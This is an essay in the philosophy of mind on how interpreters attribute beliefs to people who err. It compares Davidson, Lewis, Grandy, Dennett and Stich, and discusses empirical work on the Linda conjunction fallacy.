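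Davidson first wrote of maximizing agreement between speaker and interpreter, but in the same 1973 paper he began to write of optimizing it. An interpreter who optimizes agreement treats some errors as more likely than others and some as more damaging to understanding. Gibson collects several later remarks in which Davidson says similar things, including one that allows more disagreement about how things are than about how they look. This fits Paul well, since he and the interpreter agree that the glass looks as if it contains a martini and disagree only about whether it does. On Gibson's reading, Davidson's interpreter should mainly avoid attributing beliefs that the speaker has no good grounds for. A belief about the man in the garden would be groundless, so Grandy's example doesn't count against Davidson's considered view.

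David Lewis, another American philosopher, gave a more detailed account in a paper that shares its title with Davidson's. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the light that reaches his eyes and the way his body moves. He asks how these facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means, and proposes six constraints on the answer:

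- Charity: Karl should believe and desire what we think he ought to, with allowances for his evidence and training.
- Rationalization: his beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Ideally, each action should have the highest expected utility of those available to him, given his beliefs and desires.
- Truthfulness: he and the people he talks to should share a convention of speaking truthfully. If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, Karl should want to avoid saying it when there is no lion, and should expect the same of others.
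- Generativity: finitely many rules, preferably simple ones, should determine the truth conditions of his sentences.
- Manifestation: his beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say.
- Triangle: he should have the same beliefs and desires whether we express them in his language or in ours.

Lewis makes the allowance in his principle of charity more precise. There should be a single method of learning from experience that would lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly his. There should also be a single set of basic values that would produce roughly our desires given our beliefs, and roughly Karl's desires given his beliefs. Lewis says "roughly" because training can change a person's methods and values. Karl, for example, may never have learned to beware of hasty generalisation, or to like raw eel.

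If Paul takes Karl's place, light has reached his eyes from the man with the glass but not from the man in the garden. Any sensible method would lead him from this evidence to beliefs about the man he sees. If he then walks over to that man to talk philosophy, Rationalization supports the same interpretation. Truthfulness and Generativity count against making his remark true by supposing that "martini" means any drink in a martini glass and "philosopher" means dentist, because the words must keep those meanings in all the other conversations in which Paul uses them.

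### Maximizing knowledge or rationality

Siantonas compares two more recent proposals. Timothy Williamson (2007) holds that the correct interpretation makes a person as knowledgeable as possible. J. Robert G. Williams (2020) holds that it makes the person as rational as possible, responding well to reasons for belief and for action.

Williams's view favours the man in front of Paul, because what Paul can see gives him some reason to think that this man has a martini but no reason to believe anything about the man in the garden.

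Williamson's proposal does not settle which man Paul is thinking about if we consider only his remark. Paul would not know that the man in the garden is a philosopher, because that belief would be true only by luck, and he would not know that the man in front of him is one, because that belief would be false. An interpreter therefore has to consider the rest of what Paul thinks. He knows that the man is standing nearby and holding a glass, but he would know neither if his thoughts were about the man in the garden.

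Siantonas proposes as a compromise that the correct interpretation is the one that makes a person best *disposed* to know. He gives the example of someone who could learn about trains from the timetable boards or by overhearing the station staff. The boards are the better source, even if they are occasionally wrong. Similarly, looking at people is usually a good way to learn about them, so Paul can be following a good method and still be wrong about this man.

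| Principle | What the interpreter looks for | Whom Paul's belief is about |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson's rule, applied only to this remark | The most true statements | The man in the garden |
| Jackman's weighted rule | Truth for the firmest commitments | The man in view |
| Quine | No absurd or startling errors | Probably the man in view |
| Davidson's optimal agreement | Agreement, with room for intelligible error | The man in view |
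| Grandy's humanity | Attitudes related as ours are | The man in view |
| Lewis's constraints | The best overall fit with six principles | The man in view |
| Williamson | The most knowledge | The man in view, once his other beliefs count |
| Williams | The most rational responses to reasons | The man in view |

Grandy's example therefore refutes only the simplest kind of truth-maximizing. Choosing among the other principles requires cases that involve more error.

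### Populations that are wrong for understandable reasons

Davidson's emphasis on truth led him to suggest, on Siantonas's reading of "Thought and Talk" (1975), that nobody has ever really believed that the earth is flat. If people are wrong enough about the earth, it becomes doubtful that they are thinking about it at all. An interpreter who wanted their beliefs to come out true could interpret their word for "earth" as meaning the region they knew, much of which may have been fairly flat.

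But Aristotle argued against earlier thinkers who held that the earth is flat, naming Anaximenes, Anaxagoras and Democritus. If their word meant only the local region, they were not disagreeing with him. Siantonas points out that the belief was not especially unreasonable before people had compelling evidence against it, such as observations of different stars from distant places. Under the principle of humanity, the interpreter imagines having only the evidence they had, and expects that she would have thought the same. She can therefore attribute the false belief to a whole population without supposing that its members reason badly.

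The same question arises about mathematics. According to error-theoretic nominalism, numbers and other abstract objects do not exist, so many of the mathematical sentences that nearly everyone accepts are false. *Charity And Error-Theoretic Nominalism* asks whether any well-supported principle of charity is strong enough to rule this out. It concludes that the principle strong enough to do so is probably false, and proposes a weaker one. If that is right, philosophers cannot dismiss an error theory merely because it implies that nearly everyone is mistaken.

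The principle of humanity also allows for some bad reasoning. Davidson assesses relations among beliefs by the standards of good reasoning, but Gibson, following Edward Stein, reads Grandy as allowing for how people actually reason, including when they reason badly. In the card experiment, many students wrongly turned over the 5 and left the 4 alone. An interpreter who would be tempted to do the same can understand their choice without assuming they misunderstood the instructions. An interpreter who maximizes rationality may reach the same conclusion, but only if the other interpretations would make the students even less rational.

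The principle of humanity therefore allows systematic error when the error is familiar. It still rules out a good deal of irrationality, because an interpreter who reasons fairly well must find that others do too. How much it rules out depends on how well people actually reason. If psychologists discovered that people reason much worse than we thought, we would think less of our own reasoning and lower the standard for interpreting others accordingly.

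### Whose psychology sets the standard?

A guest who tends to assume that bearded men are philosophers will find Paul's remark easier to explain than a more cautious guest will. If similarity to the interpreter determines what Paul believes, the two guests might both be right even when they attribute different beliefs to him.

One solution is to choose an ideal interpreter. The blog post *Maximizing similarity and charity* considers a case where interpretation A makes someone more like the ordinary human interpreting him, while interpretation B makes him more like an omniscient saint. If similarity to the saint determines what he believes, the human interpreter should choose B. But then she can no longer use similarity to herself as her guide, and the principle of humanity loses much of its appeal as an account of how people understand one another.

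The standard could instead come from the kind of creature the person is. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) admitted that he had stated the problem too individualistically by considering only the facts about Karl. That would have been appropriate if Karl were the only one of his kind. Comparing Paul with human beings in general would stop his beliefs from varying with the habits of whichever guest was listening.

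Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore's *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?* objects to tying belief to the interpreter at all. It discusses the view that when Smith says "John believes that it's raining", he means roughly that John is in a state that would normally cause Smith to say "It's raining". (Stich developed an account of belief attribution based on similarity to the speaker.) Fodor and Lepore imagine a three-year-old who hears Smith talking about the analytic/synthetic distinction and thinks, correctly, that Smith has beliefs about it that she cannot understand or express. On this view, the child's thought contradicts itself, because it implies both that Smith is in a state that would normally cause her to express those beliefs and that there is no such state. But Smith's ability to hold these beliefs surely does not depend on what a three-year-old can say.

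The objection is strong against that account of what belief sentences mean but weaker against Grandy's principle, which concerns how attitudes are related to one another and to the world. The child can suppose that Smith's beliefs are related much as hers are, even if she can't state his beliefs. If the principle of humanity is only a guide to interpretation, her limits restrict what she can find out about Smith's beliefs without changing what he believes.

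Fodor and Lepore also observe that an attribution can be relative to an interpreter and still be objectively true or false. For example, there may be a fact about whether John is in the state that would make Smith say "It's raining". So the problem is that the two guests at the party would each have a different fact in mind, and neither seems to be the one we wanted when we asked what Paul believes.

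Gibson takes a further worry from Hans-Johann Glock: an interpreter seems to need to know a speaker's beliefs and desires before she can imagine herself in his position. Gibson replies that she can start from the speaker's physical situation and compare whole interpretations to see which one relates his attitudes to it most naturally. But she still has to know which relations are natural for human beings. If she learns this by examining her own attitudes, or from psychological research, she relies on earlier attributions of belief. This is no obstacle in everyday life, but it is a problem for an interpretationist who wants to use the principle of humanity to explain what having a belief is. Gibson suggests that she could avoid the circularity if the concept of belief included some of these relations, even some that are not rational norms.

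### Minds unlike ours

The more interpreters rely on resemblance to human beings, the less they can conclude about creatures unlike us. Lewis distinguishes two claims in our everyday theory of persons. The first, true by definition, is that something counts as a system of beliefs, desires and meanings only if it more or less conforms to the theory's principles. The second, an empirical claim, is that almost every human being has such a system. That leaves open whether other creatures do, and by the first claim, a creature that departed far enough from the principles would have no beliefs.

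Colin McGinn, a British philosopher, drew a different conclusion in a paper that Siantonas discusses. McGinn holds that we have to interpret people as generally trusting their experience. He applies this to a brain in a vat that electrodes stimulate so that it seems to see a round red object. An interpreter who follows him would say the brain falsely believes that such an object is in front of it, and can go on to find the brain wrong about nearly everything around it. An interpreter using the principle of humanity would probably agree, since we would believe the same in the brain's place.

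McGinn then considers a being that systematically distrusts its own experience. He accepts that such a being is possible but says that we could not interpret it. If he is right, our failure to find beliefs in a very strange creature would not show that it has none. Anyone who thinks that having beliefs partly consists in resembling us would have to deny this, and would need a reason for judging every possible mind by human psychology. Grandy's argument from prediction shows why modelling others on ourselves is useful when they are like us, as Paul is, but it does not supply that reason.

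## A boy who gives the wrong change

Paul was wrong about what was in a glass, but he reasoned sensibly from what he could see. Stephen Stich's example against Dennett concerns a mistake in reasoning. A neighbourhood boy sells Stich a drink at a lemonade stand and gives him two cents too little change. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, Stich (2011) says his first thought would be that the boy is not yet very good at doing sums in his head. He would not suppose that the boy thinks a quarter is worth only 23 cents or wants to cheat him.

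This explanation attributes both beliefs and bad reasoning to the boy. Stich first published the paper in 1981 to criticize Dennett, who had argued that we attribute beliefs to something by assuming it is rational.

### The intentional stance

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three ways in which someone playing chess against a computer could try to predict its next move:

- From the physical stance, she would start from the physical state of the machine and use the laws of nature to trace the effects of her last move until the computer printed its reply. This would work in principle, but there are far too many variables for anyone to do it.
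- From the design stance, she would follow the instructions in the program and assume that nothing breaks down. Dennett thought the best chess programs of the time were already too complex for even their designers to do this.
- From the intentional stance, she would work out the best move, given the aims and rules of chess and the information the computer has, and expect the computer to make it.

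A player who adopts the intentional stance treats the computer as if it wanted to win and believed, say, that her queen was undefended. Dennett calls anything an intentional system if we can usefully predict its behaviour this way. He argued that the player will make the same prediction whether she talks about the computer's beliefs or its stored information. He did not claim that the computer really has beliefs.

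She also doesn't commit to any view of how the machine works inside. Stich reports an example of Dennett's in which one robot reaches its decisions by the same steps as a woman called Mary, and another by quite different steps. If both act as Mary would, attributing Mary's beliefs and desires to them predicts their actions equally well.

Dennett thought that we understand people in the same way. In "Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology" (1981) he gave three rough rules for doing so:

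1. A system has the beliefs it ought to have, given what it can perceive, what it needs to know and its history.
2. It has the desires it ought to have, given its biological needs and the most practicable ways of satisfying them.
3. It does what it would be rational for an agent with those beliefs and desires to do.

Suppose a mouse sees a cat to its left and cheese to its right. By the first two rules, it believes both are there, and it wants to eat and to stay alive. By the third, we predict that it will go right. But this prediction also relies on the mouse inferring from the cat's position that it had better not go left. Dennett argues that unless we assume a creature believes what follows from its beliefs, we cannot rule out its doing something utterly stupid, and so attributing beliefs to it would not help us predict what it will do.

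Suppose the lemonade costs 12 cents and the customer pays with a quarter. The boy ought to believe that he owes 13 cents and, if he is honest, ought to hand them over, but he hands over 11.

### Dennett's argument and Stich's reply

According to Dennett, when a prediction of this kind fails, we first suspect that the person lacked some information or wanted something we hadn't thought of, and only later question his rationality. In extreme cases we give up the intentional stance and predict his behaviour from the design stance, as Dennett thinks we sometimes do with the insane.

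He then considers someone who sincerely says contradictory things. A shopkeeper might insist that his shop made a profit in every month last year and also that it lost money in March. Dennett's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We explain and predict what people do by assuming that they think and act rationally, given their beliefs and desires.
2. If we go on assuming that the shopkeeper is rational, we have to say that he doesn't mean or understand what he is saying. But people are normally the best authorities on their own beliefs.
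3. If we take him at his word, we attribute an irrational set of beliefs to him, and we can no longer use the assumption of rationality to explain or predict what he does.
4. Neither position is stable, so "there is no coherent Intentional description of such an impasse".

Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, argues that if this were true, no experiment, including the card problem, could show that people regularly make irrational inferences. To infer something is to form a new belief from old ones. If a person who reasons irrationally has no beliefs, he makes no inferences, including bad ones.

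Stich replies that Dennett has confused ordinary beliefs with the beliefs of an ideally rational system. An ideal system would believe everything that followed from its beliefs and would never believe a contradiction, so it is trivially true that nobody can coherently describe it as irrational. But we can coherently describe a man who has miscalculated the balance in his checking account.

Stich also imagines an astronaut who sets his controls wrongly and sends his spacecraft into a spin. His computer was down, so he may have miscalculated the setting by hand, or he may have forgotten to allow for the gravity of a nearby asteroid that he could see through the window. We give explanations like these all the time, and we rely on them when we excuse people or call them absent-minded. We also say that people have desires they ought not to have. Smith knows that chocolate will give him a week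 of painful hives, but he wants the bar at the checkout, and he buys and eats it. If people had only the desires they ought to have, we could not say that he wanted it.

The third step of Dennett's argument is the weakest. The shopkeeper's contradiction makes it hard to predict what he will write in his annual accounts, but we can still predict that he will open the shop in the morning. Regular errors can even help us predict behavior, as with the woman who always underestimates her walk to lunch. A boy who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, for example, will give 12 cents in change instead of 8 when he sells a glass for 17 cents and takes a quarter.

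### The hard line and the soft line

Stich reads Dennett as dealing with irrationality in two ways. On what Stich calls the hard line, the interpreter keeps the ideal of perfect rationality and treats departures from it as rare, or as cases where descriptions in terms of beliefs no longer apply. On the soft line, she can adapt the ideal by describing imperfect systems, each with particular limits on its memory or reasoning, and finding which one best predicts the behavior of a given person or species. The boy might then be a fairly rational system that is bad at subtraction.

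The 1971 paper gives some support to the soft line. In it, Dennett says that every actual intentional system is imperfect. He imagines a creature that draws a simple kind of inference about some subjects but not about others, and suggests that we could describe it with a separate rule for each subject. But as we discover more imperfections, our predictions become more cumbersome, and eventually we give up the assumption of rationality altogether.

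But he also doubts that there is any principled way to say how much imperfection belief allows. An ideal believer would make every valid inference, and something that made none would have no beliefs. Dennett asks what reason we could have for choosing a point in between. (Christopher Cherniak later proposed one under the name of minimal rationality.)

Dennett compares the soft line to adding an "Official Tolerance Rule" to chess. Suppose that in a large population of poor players, the average game contains three illegal moves that neither player notices. We would say that these people are trying to follow the rules of chess and sometimes failing, not that they are playing a different game that permits three illegal moves. Similarly, someone who refuses to accept a consequence of what she has said cannot defend herself by appealing to a rule that excuses her.

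This is a good reason to think that beliefs are subject to norms, but it doesn't support the hard line. The poor players are still playing chess even when they make illegal moves. Likewise, people can break the norms of rationality and still have beliefs. Dennett says that to predict what the players actually do, we should talk about their tendencies to push pieces of wood around a board instead of chess moves. But an observer might well predict that a beginner will try to castle out of check again, and she would have to understand the game to make that prediction.

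By 1981 Dennett granted that we use what we have learned about people's failings to correct our predictions, but he insisted that this knowledge is "laid over a fundamental generative and normative framework". Stich thinks the soft line is clearly better than the hard line, but he wants to drop the ideal of rationality altogether.

### Oscar, Otto and similarity to ourselves

Stich describes two factory employees to show which failures of reasoning we find intelligible. Oscar is a safety engineer who must stop any operation that might cause an explosion. An explosion happens, and three years later a board of inquiry asks him why he didn't prevent it. His data logically entailed an equation that any competent engineer would recognise as a sign of danger. But nobody knew about the entailment at the time, because it depends on a theorem that no one proved until six months after the accident.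 Oscar didn't believe the equation, though an ideally rational person in his position would have, and the board will accept his excuse.

Otto's job is to memorise a list of instructions, one of which is to order an evacuation if the red light flashes. The light flashes and he does nothing. The board will suspect that he was asleep, never learned the list or had a sinister motive. Otto claims he knew the instruction, saw the light and was paying attention, but it never occurred to him to order the evacuation. Stich says this will not excuse him, because we cannot imagine ourselves being irrational in that way.

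Stich concludes that we measure other people against ourselves. On his account, to say that someone believes it is raining is to say that he is in a state similar to the one that would lead us to say sincerely, "It is raining." Among other things, the two states must lead to similar inferences. We can easily say what the boy believes about coins if he draws much the same conclusions from his beliefs as we would, apart from an occasional wrong sum, but we have no comfortable way to express someone's beliefs in our words when his inferences are very different from ours. This resembles the principle of humanity, but Stich offers it as an account of what belief attributions mean.

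How similar the states must be depends on why we are talking about them. In an example Stich takes from Dennett, Jacques shoots Pierre dead in Trafalgar Square, and Boris reads about it in *Pravda*. Both believe that a Frenchman has committed a murder in Trafalgar Square, though this will affect their lives very differently. Dennett thought the example showed that a shared belief need not be a shared inner state. Stich answers that their states need only be similar enough for the purposes of the conversation.

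Stich argues that his account explains everything that Dennett's does. Blatant contradictions make us doubt that we have understood someone, because we can't imagine believing them ourselves. Mistakes in arithmetic don't have this effect, because we make them too. Stich thinks Davidson agrees with him here, since Davidson held that we can identify people's beliefs only if they have a pattern of beliefs much like our own, and did not appeal to an ideally rational system.

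The case of Otto shows that the boundary is unclear. People do go blank in emergencies, and a board whose members had seen this happen might believe him. That fits quite well with Stich's account, in which what we can understand depends on what is familiar to us.

Similarity can also fail without any bad reasoning. In *Replies to Critics*, Stich recalls Mrs. T, an old woman based on a real patient. She was shocked as a young woman by the assassination of President McKinley in 1901, but a disease later gradually destroyed her memory. Near the end of her life she could still say that McKinley was assassinated, but she could not say what death was or whether she herself was dead. Stich thought that people would no longer say she believed McKinley was assassinated, because she had lost nearly all the related beliefs. If so, his account limits how ignorant a believer can be, as well as how irrational.

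Stich later had doubts about the evidence for this. He had relied on his own intuitions and those of a few colleagues and graduate students, and subsequent research suggested that philosophers' intuitions often differ from other people's. The same doubt applies to the Otto case, since Stich predicted what a board of inquiry would say without asking one.

### The argument from natural selection

Dennett also had an evolutionary reason to expect believers to be rational. In the 1971 paper he imagines travelling to a planet whose inhabitants are utterly unlike us. If natural selection had shaped them, he says, we could assume that they generally respond to their surroundings in ways that help them survive and reproduce. We could then work out what they need and what information would help them get it, and attribute beliefs and desires to them accordingly. Jerry Fodor went further and claimed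 that, thanks to natural selection, "organisms either know the elements of logic or become posthumous".

Stich reconstructs the argument like this:

1. Natural selection favours ways of making inferences that generally produce true beliefs, because true beliefs generally help an organism to cope with its environment.
2. A way of making inferences that generally produces true beliefs is rational.
3. So natural selection favours rational ways of making inferences.

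Stich cites experiments against the first premise by John Garcia and his colleagues, who gave rats food or water with a distinctive flavour and then enough radiation to make them ill. After a single episode, the rats strongly avoided that flavour. Other laboratories found the same effect even when the radiation came twelve hours after the meal. The rats did not learn to avoid the cage where they had eaten, or food pellets of the same size. If they had eaten two things before falling ill, they were more likely to avoid the unfamiliar one than the one they had eaten last.

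The rats behave as though they believe that anything with that flavour will make them ill. This is false in the laboratory, and Stich suspects that it is usually false in the wild too, because most of the illnesses rats suffer probably come from infections that food does not carry. He admits this is a guess. If he is right, natural selection can easily explain the aversion, since a rat loses little by avoiding a harmless food but may die if it eats a poisonous one.

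The rats may not have a false belief, however. A person who thought a mushroom had a one-in-ten chance of killing her would rationally leave it alone without believing it was poisonous, and the rats' behaviour fits this description as well as it fits Stich's. Stich considers a related objection, that an aversion is not a belief at all, and replies that natural selection could just as well produce inferences that are usually wrong but are right when it matters most. His reply shows that the first premise is not guaranteed, though the rats are not a clear counterexample.

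Stich illustrates his objection to the second premise with a toad that learns from one unpleasant experience not to eat a certain millipede. But the same toad will keep swallowing small metal pellets rolled past it until it is full. Eating small things that roll past and don't taste bad is presumably a good policy where toads usually live. Stich is inclined to say that applying it to the pellets is not rational, although he has some sympathy with readers who don't know what would count as rational for a toad.

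He thinks people make the same kind of mistake when they rely on a rule of thumb in circumstances where it doesn't work. For example, people tend to expect great events to have great causes. This expectation may have served hunter-gatherers well, but it is a poor guide to what causes a disease. A reliable habit can lead to irrational conclusions in unfamiliar conditions, so the second premise looks false.

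Defining a rational inference as one that natural selection favours could rescue the argument, but we could then no longer use logic and probability theory to work out what a rational creature would believe. We would have to study its physiology and history instead. The definition also wouldn't rebut the psychologists' claim that people violate the norms of logic and probability.

Even a sound version of the argument would show only that evolved creatures are in fact rational, not that an irrational believer is impossible. Dennett makes that stronger claim in the 1971 paper, where he says that a system producing mostly false beliefs would not deserve to be called a belief system. But this is a claim about the concept of belief, and facts about natural selection don't support it.

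### Dennett's answers

Dennett replied to criticisms like these in "Making Sense of Ourselves" and "True Believers", both from 1981. In the first, he denied that being rational simply means obeying the rules of logic. A rational person need not believe every consequence of her beliefs, for example. He used "rational" as a general term of approval for ways of thinking and left open which ways deserve it. In "True Believers" he recommended starting from an ideal of perfect rationality and revising it downward as we learn about a person's limitations.

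This deals with Oscar, who did nothing that deserves criticism. But Stich had already asked what it means to say that someone *ought* to believe something. He doubts that any general theory could settle whether Descartes ought to have believed his own theory that vortices move the planets, or whether a frog ought to believe that there is an insect to its right or only that there is food there. His doubt is reasonable, but it matters less in simple cases like the boy's, where everyone agrees that he ought to have given 13 cents in change.

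Dennett's other answer is that there may be no exact fact about what a muddled person believes. He points out that if the customer mentions the missing two cents, we expect the boy to be surprised, apologise and hand them over. We expect this because we think he did not want to cheat and believed he had given the right change. It is harder to say what he believed about the sum. Perhaps he thought 25 minus 12 is 11, or perhaps he lost count while picking out the coins. If neither attribution predicts his behaviour better, Dennett sees no reason to think one of them must be correct.

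Stich can reply that beliefs are inner states that cause what people do, so one of these explanations may be right even if nobody can tell which. He finds some support in Dennett's admission that we would have to think again if some apparent people turned out to be puppets remotely controlled by Martians. The puppets' behaviour would be as predictable as before, so Stich infers that our ordinary concept of belief involves more than predictability. That seems right, but it does not follow that the boy had a definite belief about the sum. He may have handed over the coins without settling on any answer, in which case Dennett would be right about this detail.

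### Whether Stich only moves the limit

Stich is right that our first reaction to the boy makes sense, and right about what that reaction is. We can attribute beliefs to him and also say that he reasoned badly from them. But, as with the students and the cards, we can call this a mistake only because we assume the boy is rational in other ways. If he had answered the customer by handing over a shoe and then a leaf, we would have no reason to think he was bad at sums. The example refutes the claim that believers must be perfectly rational, but it is compatible with graded charity.

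Stich accepts a limit too. He says that if someone makes a huge number of mistakes and ends up with many bizarre beliefs, we become increasingly reluctant to attribute beliefs to him at all. Most of us reason fairly well about everyday matters, so a massively irrational person would be very unlike us. So in practice, Stich and Dennett would often stop attributing beliefs at about the same point.

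Stich and Dennett disagree about what follows when we can no longer say what someone believes. For Stich, a belief is a state with a certain role in causing behaviour, and we can say *which* belief it is only if the person is similar enough to us. A very strange person might therefore have beliefs that we could not put into words, much as McGinn allowed for a being that we could not interpret. Dennett cannot easily allow for this, because he does not think that having beliefs requires any particular kind of inner state.

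Like the principle of humanity, Stich's account allows for systematic errors that the interpreter shares. People who all made the same mistakes in estimating probabilities could even discover that they were reasoning badly. Stich thinks we criticise an inference by comparing it with the standards of experts, such as statisticians, and most people may fall short of those standards. A statistician who remembers making the same mistakes before her training can easily understand people who still make them. So on this account, someone can coherently call a whole population systematically irrational, as long as the errors are familiar.

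But similarity helps people interpret each other only if their thinking has some pattern. Two people who drew conclusions at random would be alike in that respect, but neither could use the similarity to work out what the other believed or would do next.

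## Students who rank a conjunction above one of its parts

The boy at the lemonade stand made a single mistake, but the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman studied mistakes about probability that most people make in the same direction. Their best-known example involves one of the simplest rules of probability, so it is a good test of how much systematic error an interpreter can attribute to people who clearly have beliefs.

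### The Linda problem

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) gave 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia a short description of an imaginary woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared a great deal about discrimination and social justice as a student, and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students had to tick the more probable of two statements, "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement".

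The second statement cannot be more probable than the first, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In general, P(A and B) ≤ P(B). But 85 per cent of the students ticked the second statement. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

Tversky and Kahneman explained this error by the representativeness heuristic. People judge how well a statement matches the description instead of how probable it is. In a longer version of the problem, which included the same two statements in a list of eight, one group of students ranked the statements by probability and another ranked them by how closely Linda resembled a typical member of the category each statement described. The two groups' average rankings were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.98. Students can reasonably think that Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than a bank teller, but they are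 mistaken to treat that resemblance as probability. When the experimenters left out the description and said only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, almost no one ranked the conjunction above one of its parts.

In the longer version, 85 per cent of doctoral students who had taken advanced courses in probability made the error, compared with 89 per cent of beginners. Training helped more when the comparison was easy to see. In a short version, 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses rated the two statements, and 36 per cent rated the feminist bank teller as more likely.

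### Other ways to understand the answers

An interpreter who follows the principle of charity will look for a reading of the question that makes the students' answer correct. Tversky and Kahneman agreed that psychologists should apply "interpretive charity", but not to the point of excusing errors with interpretations that the people would reject. They had already applied it to one group, most of whom thought that a certain description was more likely to fit a physical education teacher than a teacher. That answer may not have been a mistake, because people may use "teacher" in a sense that leaves out physical education teachers, just as they often use "animal" in a sense that leaves out insects.

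The students may have understood "bank teller" in a similar way. If a menu lists soup and soup with bread, customers will assume that the first comes without bread. Likewise, "Linda is a bank teller" may suggest that she is not a feminist when it appears next to an option that mentions feminism. To test this, Tversky and Kahneman reworded the statement to say that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the feminist movement. Of 75 students, 57 per cent still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. But this test isn't conclusive, because some students seem to have taken the new wording as a hint that Linda had feminist leanings.

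In an experiment that dealt with the problem more directly, Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 specialists in internal medicine to rank symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them. One patient had a blood clot in the lung, which often causes shortness of breath but very rarely causes partial paralysis. On average over five such cases, 91 per cent of the doctors ranked the combination of a common symptom and a rare one above the rare one alone. Afterwards the experimenters asked 62 of them whether they had taken a symptom to be the patient's only one or one among others. Sixty said one among others, so their rankings broke the rule.

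The word "probable" may also explain the students' ranking. Someone who asks what Linda is doing these days will learn more from "She's a bank teller and active in the feminist movement" than from "She's a bank teller", and the students may have been choosing the more informative answer. Tversky and Kahneman therefore asked 60 students which statement they would bet on if they could win $10. A bet on the feminist bank teller can win only if a bet on the bank teller would win too, but 56 per cent chose the feminist bank teller.

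Another experiment avoided the words "probable" and "and". The experimenters would roll a die with four green faces and two red ones 20 times. Students chose a sequence of colours and would win $25 if it came up on successive rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the beginning, so it could not come up unless the shorter one did. About two-thirds of the 260 students chose the longer sequence, which has a more typical proportion of greens. The 125 who played for real money did no better than the rest.

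The psychologist Ralph Hertwig suspected that the ambiguity of "and" misled participants. A host who invites "friends and colleagues" doesn't mean only the people who are both, and "bank tellers and feminists" could similarly cover everyone in either group. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) tested this with 1,032 people online in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. Each participant saw one description and estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fit it. The average estimates were 9.9 for "bank tellers", 18.8 for "bank tellers and feminists" and 19.6 for "bank tellers and are feminists". The last wording is hard to read as covering people who are only one or the other, but it did not lower the average estimate.

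The effect did not appear for a second character, James, a dropout from a bohemian family. Participants estimated that 18.4 of 100 people like him were Republicans and about 15 were both Republicans and artists. Chandrashekar and colleagues consider this a probable failure to replicate the earlier finding, so the error seems to depend on the details of the story.

Using separate groups avoids one possible misunderstanding, because people who never see the word "feminist" have no reason to think that "bank teller" excludes feminists. But if each person answers only one of the questions, no one contradicts herself, and the averages show only that people like these would probably do so. The doctors and the dice players, however, made both judgements themselves. Together, the two kinds of experiment make it very unlikely that misunderstanding explains all the errors.

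### Versions that produce fewer errors

Some changes to the question make students much less likely to rank a conjunction above one of its parts. Tversky and Kahneman described a health survey of men in British Columbia and asked students to estimate how many of the men had had a heart attack, and how many were over 55 and had had a heart attack. Some students answered in percentages and others in numbers out of 100 men. Some first estimated how many of the men were over 55.

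| Share who made the error | Percentages | Numbers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the question about age | 65% | 25% |
| With the question about age | 31% | 11% |

Some of the 65 per cent may have misread the question as asking how many of the men over 55 had had a heart attack. When the experimenters put that question to another group, the average answer was 59 per cent. The students who made the error had given an average of 45 per cent for the original question, so they had not all misread it this way. But some of them may have, since a mixture of misreadings and mistakes could also produce an average below 59 per cent.

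Imagining a hundred men makes it easier to see that one group is part of the other, but it does not help everyone. *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making* (Marshall and Meins, 2026) describes a game in which people have only numbers to interpret. A single player draws from a bag of two blue chips and eight red ones, and wins by drawing blue. In a team of two, one player has the same mixture and the other has eight blue chips and two red ones, and the team wins only if both draw blue. The single player's chance is 0.2 and the team's is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. In an earlier experiment, 29 per cent of adults thought the team was more likely to win. Marshall and Meins found that adults who made more errors of this kind also tended to make more errors about people like Linda. Asking adults to think aloud reduced their errors about people but not about chips.

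A student who admitted that the conjunction rule was valid told Tversky and Kahneman, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." If many students thought this, a reward for the right answer should reduce the error. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, repeated the version with two statements at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Without a reward, 58 per cent of 86 students made the error, well below the original 85 per cent. In a second group of 94, each offered $4 for the right answer, 33 per cent did. But the experimenters also told the second group that there was a correct answer. That may have changed how the students understood the task, so extra effort may not explain the whole improvement. Most other experiments with rewards found no clear effect individually, though their combined results suggest a modest one.

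Discussion also reduced the error. When students talked in groups of three before answering separately, 26 per cent made it without a reward and 10 per cent with one. If one student who saw the answer could always persuade the other two, the first figure should be about 20 per cent, since 0.58 × 0.58 × 0.58 ≈ 0.20. Charness and colleagues observe that the groups did not do quite that well. Either some students kept the right answer to themselves or others heard it and were not convinced. Charness and colleagues conclude that the fallacy is no serious concern for economics, where people usually have money at stake and can ask for advice. That may be so, but the third of students who erred alone with a reward on offer also matter to the question of what a believer can get wrong.

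### What the experimenter assumes

As with the card problem, the experimenter can score an answer as an error only by assuming that the student understands the question, wants to answer it and ticks the statement that she thinks is more probable. Here the experimenter must also assume that she means the same thing by "bank teller" in both statements and has drawn sensible conclusions from the description, for example that Linda is probably a feminist. If she is betting, the experimenter must assume that she wants the money and knows when the bet pays. Students who ticked at random would have split evenly, but 85 per cent chose the same statement, which partly supports these assumptions. In Stich's terms, the students are also similar enough to us for their mistake to make sense, since most of us are tempted by the wrong answer.

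The Linda problem therefore supports graded charity. The experimenter finds one failure among many successes, and some of those successes help to produce the failure. A student who couldn't infer from the description that Linda is probably a feminist would have no reason to prefer the second statement. But this doesn't show that the student made no error. An interpreter who kept revising the meanings of "probable", "and" and "bank teller" until the answer was correct would have to ignore the doctors' account of how they understood the question.

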